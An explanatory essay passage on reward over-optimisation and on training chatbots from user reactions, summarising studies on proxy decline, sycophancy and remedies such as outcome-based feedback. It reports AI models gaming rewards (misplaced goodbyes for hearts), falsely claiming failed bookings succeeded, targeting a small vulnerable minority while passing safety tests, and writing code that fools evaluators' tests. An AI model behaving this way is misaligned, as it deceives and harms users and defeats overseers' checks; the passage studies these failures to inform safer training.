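With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of 6 answers gives $d \approx 1$ and a gold score of about 0.74. The gold score peaks at 1.0 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which takes about 148 answers. With 22,000 answers, $d$ is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75, although the chosen answer's proxy score has kept rising. For reinforcement learning with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at $d \approx 2.7$ and has lost all its gain by $d \approx 7.4$.

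One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the proxy scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Among 100 answers, the proxy gave its highest score, 0.90, to a muddled description of a tornado, which the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for single questions don't follow the curve closely, and among 30,000 answers the proxy's highest-scoring answer was a pothole, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge.

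Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could take more optimisation before the gold score fell. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 they did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It didn't raise the gold score achievable at a given KL distance from the starting model, though they warn that this result might depend on their training settings.

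Gao and colleagues' curve measures only how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from. They note that labels can also depart from what people really want, which their experiment doesn't capture. An AI that predicted the woman's smile perfectly would produce no such curve, but its reward would still be misspecified, because her smile can differ from what she really wants.

### What later measurements added

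Some newer training methods use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that they have the same problem. The formula that describes the decline under reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and correcting for answer length didn't prevent it.

Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a limit $K$ on the KL distance, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

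$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

The formula comes from a simplified model of choosing among answers. When tested with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which justifies twice the KL distance but multiplies the possible gain by only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.4. Letting the policy drift beyond what the data supports brings no further gain and risks a decline.

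Developers can also collect fresh reactions as the system changes. If they split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$, assuming the coefficients stay the same in every round. Going from one round to two would then help as much as going from four to eight. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

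Optimising against an imperfect proxy doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that adds the same constant to every true score still ranks all the answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. With other errors, true quality can keep improving, fall from the beginning, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the errors favour something the system can produce more of. Sketch RNN couldn't draw anything that would make people smile more at a webcam image, but a chatbot can easily say goodbye more often if goodbyes raise its score.

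### Whether mild optimisation is enough

A defender of training on reactions can accept all of this and recommend giving the reactions a small weight, combining them with other rewards, and stopping before results start to get worse. The best evidence for this view comes from Meta, where Han and colleagues found no visible reward hacking at a weight of 0.1, and hearts still rose by 9.7 percent.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, covering 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. After the public launch, the team tried each new version on real users for a week, measuring how many people used it and how much they used it. Seven of the eight versions released in this period improved on the previous one.

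Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, where successful versions had scored between 50 and 65 percent. Yet people used it 2.9 percent less, and the number of people using it hardly changed. Emoji had also multiplied around this time. A second reward model, trained on conversations from inside the company, rated the new version higher only 43.7 percent of the time, so the two models' ratings conflicted before any user saw it. The team decided to keep such scores below 65 percent from then on, and the next three versions brought the gains back.

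So moderation can work over many rounds, at least for engagement. But the 65 percent limit is based largely on one bad release, and the team could find it only because they measured engagement separately from the reward. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o included no such separate measure of sycophancy. Engagement is itself a proxy, since people can spend more time with a chatbot that does them no good. Nie and colleagues were more cautious about hearts than Han and colleagues were. Nie's team found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, used only predicted thumbs-up and predicted replies to help choose training examples, and called the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

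At a weight of 0.1, the model had more problems than "no visible reward hacking" suggests. The share of messages with "bye" nearly tripled, the helpfulness score fell slightly, and safety violations rose from 11.4 to 12.8 percent. In one of Han and colleagues' comparisons with the baseline, this version answered a user who had just said hello by saying that it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. The researchers describe such replies as "reward-hacky". They judged hacking mainly by reading samples, which works for spotting a misplaced goodbye but much less well for spotting a confident mistake about tax law.

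For future versions, they suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is high. The chatbot could then still say goodbye to someone who is leaving, but would get no reward for saying it to someone who has just arrived. A tax assistant trained this way would get no reward for pleasing the woman with a wrong answer, as long as the model that scores helpfulness detected the error.

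## When the system can mislead or change the people who react

Meta's chatbot earned extra hearts by saying goodbye at odd moments, which any user could see. A system can also get more positive reactions from people in ways they don't notice. Hibbard's ideal recogniser, which never misreads a face, would not protect against this, because the smiles would be sincere.

Suppose the tax assistant earns a reward whenever the woman smiles. It could tell her that it has filed her tax return when the filing failed, and she would smile because she can't see the error. It could recommend a deduction that pleases her today and brings a fine next year. It could also change her, by persuading her over many conversations that the tax office never checks, or by making her care more about reassurance than accuracy. An error message on her screen would reveal the failed filing, and waiting a year would reveal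 the fine. But neither would correct her reactions if she had come to want reassurance for its own sake.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn such methods from ordinary training on user feedback. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave some conversations a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the next round used the updated model. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, doesn't need two answers to the same question to compare, so it suits the feedback that companies collect from users.

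Williams and colleagues chose four settings in which they expected problems. In the first, users asked the chatbot to book something for them. In the second, users treated the chatbot as a therapist, told it about a harmful wish, such as taking drugs, and rewarded it for supporting them. In the third, users asked political questions and rewarded agreement, and the chatbot learned to endorse even extreme views. In the fourth, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and rated the chatbot's later replies more highly, so the chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users tried it. The researchers accept that this last setting is unrealistic.

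The original model mostly behaved well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

### The failed booking

In the booking setting, the chatbot tried to book a flight or something similar with a software tool, which returned an error the user couldn't see. When the chatbot mentioned the error, users tended to give it negative feedback.

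After training, the system often said the booking had succeeded. At other times it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. It also learned to keep asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

This would work even on users who weren't gullible, because anyone who believes they have a ticket will be pleased. Even a perfect recogniser of satisfaction would have rewarded the lie. A real traveller would discover the truth at the airport, but these conversations lasted only two turns, so the reward reflected the thumbs-up but not the later discovery.

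### Singling out 2 percent of users

At first, every simulated user in the therapy setting rewarded encouragement. This was unrealistic, because many people would rather hear a hard truth from a therapist. So Williams and colleagues divided the users into a vulnerable group, who still rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. Background notes in each conversation included hints that vulnerable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent.

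When only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot still learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the notes didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

A simplified calculation shows why training would bother with so few people. Suppose each user gives 1 point for the kind of reply they like and 0 for the other kind. Sound advice for everyone earns an average of 0.98, and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart earns

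$$0.98 \times 1 + 0.02 \times 1 = 1$$

A chatbot that can't tell its users apart does best by giving everyone sound advice. In this case, being better at reading people makes the harm possible. That is a problem for Hibbard's argument, which relied on a more intelligent machine reading people better.

It also makes the harm hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the trained models often scored about the same as the original. The model that targeted 2 percent of users showed no difference. When the researchers had a model trained with 10 percent vulnerable users write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, but a developer checking it for bad intentions would usually have found stated concern for the user instead.

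### What helped and what backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples from two publicly available safety datasets into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this reduced the harmful behaviour very little, even when the examples made up 75 percent of the training data. The models scored better on the safety tests, though, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the harmful behaviour was decreasing.

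Filtering the conversations with a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, worked better. It removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully, whatever rating the user had given. The researchers tried four versions, including one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and another that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

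In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, a harm that was harder for the filter to detect. In the therapy and political settings, borderline conversations passed the filter, and training on those alone could still produce a consistently harmful chatbot.

### The limits of simulated users

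Williams and colleagues built simulated users who reward harm, so it is reasonable to object that the harmful behaviour produced by training on those users' feedback doesn't forecast what would happen with real users. The researchers reply that their argument needs only a small minority of real users to give such feedback. But the simulation can't show how large that minority is, or whether its members are as easy to identify from real conversations as from a background note. The researchers didn't train on real people's feedback because it would have been expensive and, in these settings, possibly unethical.

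Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations between Claude and real users. They found a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and signs that the user was severely vulnerable in about one in 300. So a popular chatbot talks to many people whom such training could target, but the figures don't show that any company's training has taught a chatbot to single them out.

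### Evaluators who were paid to be right

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, so their only stake was in judging correctly. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it.

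Each group judged answers that a model gave before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
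| Evaluators' errors | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models became barely more accurate, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. The bottom row covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model's wrong answers really were more convincing.

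In the programming case, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with evaluators' judgements at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). After training, the model wrote incorrect programs that could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator thought of. One passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but had errors that were easier to catch. The new programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their tests.

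Carelessness doesn't explain the result, because the programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's work, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for correct answers, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding what looked right to people. Evaluators with more time might have caught more of the mistakes. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters each.

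### Whether people notice flattery

If people could tell when a chatbot was flattering them, they could rate it lower, and the problem might correct itself. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 students who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student repaired two faulty machine learning programs, one with a chatbot told to go along with their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that tended to correct them.

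With the corrective chatbot, students closed an average of 49 percent of the gap between the faulty program's score and a fully repaired one's. With the agreeable chatbot they closed 5 percent, statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Yet they did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently on helpfulness or reliability. When asked afterwards what differences they had noticed, 12 students said none, 5 mentioned things like tone or formatting, and only 7 described anything related to sycophancy. Some blamed themselves for asking poor questions.

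Some of the ratings were still informative. Students thought the corrective chatbot had offered more alternative ideas and led to more improvement in the program. Developers might therefore learn more by asking about such specifics than by asking whether a chatbot was helpful. With only 24 students and about 15 minutes per task, the study can't show whether people would notice after weeks of use.

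People's own disputes are a harder test, because the flattery is about them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a live experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9 percent higher. People called the two chatbots objective or fair about equally often.

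The researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Science* on three experiments with 2,405 people, and again found that a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

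Some users do notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described testing ChatGPT by giving it business ideas they knew were bad, asking the same question in different ways, and comparing its answers with those of rival systems. One user had been confident in a project because ChatGPT praised it, then gave it up after realising the praise meant little.

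Noshin and colleagues searched for words related to flattery, so their sample can't show what share of users notice it. It does show that people can notice flattery without objecting to it. By a rough word count, about 10 percent of the discussion was positive about such behaviour and about 9 percent was negative. Some people who were lonely or recovering from trauma valued the constant affirmation. A thumbs-up from one of them may accurately show that they valued the reply, even if the chatbot's praise is empty.

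### How agreement misleads a careful reasoner

Even careful users may form false beliefs when talking to a chatbot. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which the user makes no reasoning errors.

In the model, vaccines are safe, and the user wants to know whether they are but starts out undecided. In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one of them. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic one says whatever will most strengthen the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. She assumes the chatbot is impartial and updates her beliefs by Bayes'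 rule.

Each claim against vaccines multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$, and each claim in their favour divides the odds by the same number. She becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood once she has heard 12 more claims against vaccines than for them. This very rarely happens with an impartial chatbot. If the chatbot flatters her in every round, her first remark determines which view she becomes sure of, and in half of the simulated conversations she ended up at least 99 percent sure of the falsehood. Flattery in only 10 percent of replies raised the rate significantly. The chatbot isn't set up to convince her of anything, and it isn't given the truth either.

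Making the chatbot truthful helps, but it can still choose which truth to tell. If she says vaccines are dangerous, it can support her whenever at least one of the two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens with probability $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$. If she says they are safe, it gives her misleading evidence only when both pieces are misleading, with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If $p$ is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next fact misleads her is

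$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p)$$

This exceeds one half once $p$ is above about 0.71. If she starts from an even split and sees three more misleading facts than helpful ones, $p$ rises to 0.77. A chatbot that always flatters and never lies is then more likely to strengthen her mistake than to correct it.

Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who had been warned. She knew how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and worked out from the conversation how often this one was flattering her. She was misled much less often than the unwarned user. But a chatbot that could make things up still misled her more than an impartial one if 10 to 50 percent of its replies were flattery. Above that, the flattery became easy to detect. Flattery that used only true facts was harder to detect, and a chatbot that relied on it misled her more than an impartial one whenever it flattered her in 20 percent or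 more of its replies.

These effects on the informed user have to be small. When vaccines are safe, a correct reasoner's odds on the falsehood can't rise on average, for much the same reason that an assistant can't plan to raise its own estimate that someone liked its help. Since the informed user's odds start at 1 to 1, she can reach 99 to 1 in at most one case in 99, averaged over the levels of flattery she considered equally likely. The very high rates therefore depend on the user's wrong belief that the chatbot is impartial, and "ideal" describes only how she reasons from that belief.

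The model also gives her no other source of information. A doctor or a sceptical friend could break the cycle, at least for someone who still talks to them. Chandra and colleagues mention two men who came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, yet kept getting more delusional. The model can't explain everything about such cases, but it shows how agreement alone could turn a slight doubt into a conviction.

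### Feedback after the consequences

One remedy is to ask people for their reactions after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. For example, a customer might need an 8K television and have to rely on the chatbot to find out which models are 8K. When the researchers trained chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while customers' real results got worse. The chatbots had learned to claim features that the products lacked.

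Waiting for real purchases would be slow, and letting people suffer real losses would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what happened after the purchase, then collected ratings from a simulated customer who knew the outcome. The simulation didn't depend on what the chatbot had told the customer, so lying about the television couldn't improve the result.

They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 real people. Their measure of true utility was −1 for a product that didn't meet the customer's need and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scored 0.8.

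| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People could hardly tell the chatbots apart at first, but the outcomes were very different. This is strong evidence that later feedback helps when the customer will discover the harm.

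The new proxy is the simulated outcome. A simulator that knows the product's features can simulate the outcome well, but for the tax assistant it would have to know whether the desk is deductible. There is also a gap for people who buy nothing, who in the test with real people learned nothing more before giving their second rating. If training worked the same way, a chatbot that talked someone out of a good purchase would never be penalized for it. The booking chatbot learned to do something very similar.

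Some people never discover the harm. Sharma and colleagues found users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, for example by ending relationships or moving house. Most still held those beliefs and expressed no regret, so they would probably have given another thumbs-up if asked again later.

### Labels from other people

Developers could instead ask someone who has no stake in the answer. Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts. On average, the 11 AI models tested said the writer was not at fault in 51 percent of them. Training on the forum's judgments would therefore push a model away from flattery in many cases where the writer's own reaction might reward it.

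Those labels would measure what the forum approves of instead of what pleases the user. Each verdict came from the top-voted comment, and Cheng and colleagues say their human responses probably reflect American norms. The commenters had also read only one side of each story.

One clear advantage of third-party annotators is that a model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate its answer, so it can't single out the gullible ones, as Williams and colleagues point out. It can still learn what convinces annotators in general. This happened in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, where the new proxy was whatever looked correct to a stranger in three or ten minutes. The reliable answers to the reading questions came from three to five people with no time limit, which takes far more work than a click.

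A trained reward model can also serve as the third party. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into taking over people's judgements or confirming their false beliefs. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often such behaviour occurred. That is better than users' thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but the reward model still did little to discourage the behaviour.

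### Signals over weeks or months

Longer-term signals might reveal harm that isn't visible in a single conversation. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise language models for people's well-being, points out that companies rarely measure long-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into frequent training signals. It is much easier to record whether someone comes back.

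Experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that this would be a poor substitute. After a single conversation, people said they were 13 percent more likely to use the sycophantic chatbot again for similar questions. They didn't have to follow through, so actual returns might differ. Still, a developer who rewarded return visits could easily end up rewarding flattery.

Developers usually need a proxy even for return visits. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a system for recommending posts on Pinterest. The paper defines the ideal goal as keeping users over the long run, then replaces that goal with a "proxy user retention objective" based on what users do soon after a recommendation. If the tax assistant's developers did the same, they would have a proxy for return visits, which are themselves a proxy for whether the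 assistant's advice served the woman.

A longer horizon also gives a system more time to influence people, and researchers have predicted that training over long horizons would make manipulation worse. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to 10 steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps, but their training was too unstable at that length for the result to be conclusive.

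Hibbard's worry about altered people applies here, because the system will have had a year to change the person who rates it next year. Sharma and colleagues looked for evidence that Claude had already distorted users' values and found none. But their method could detect such a change only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation, and someone who has come to want something different may not see any harm.
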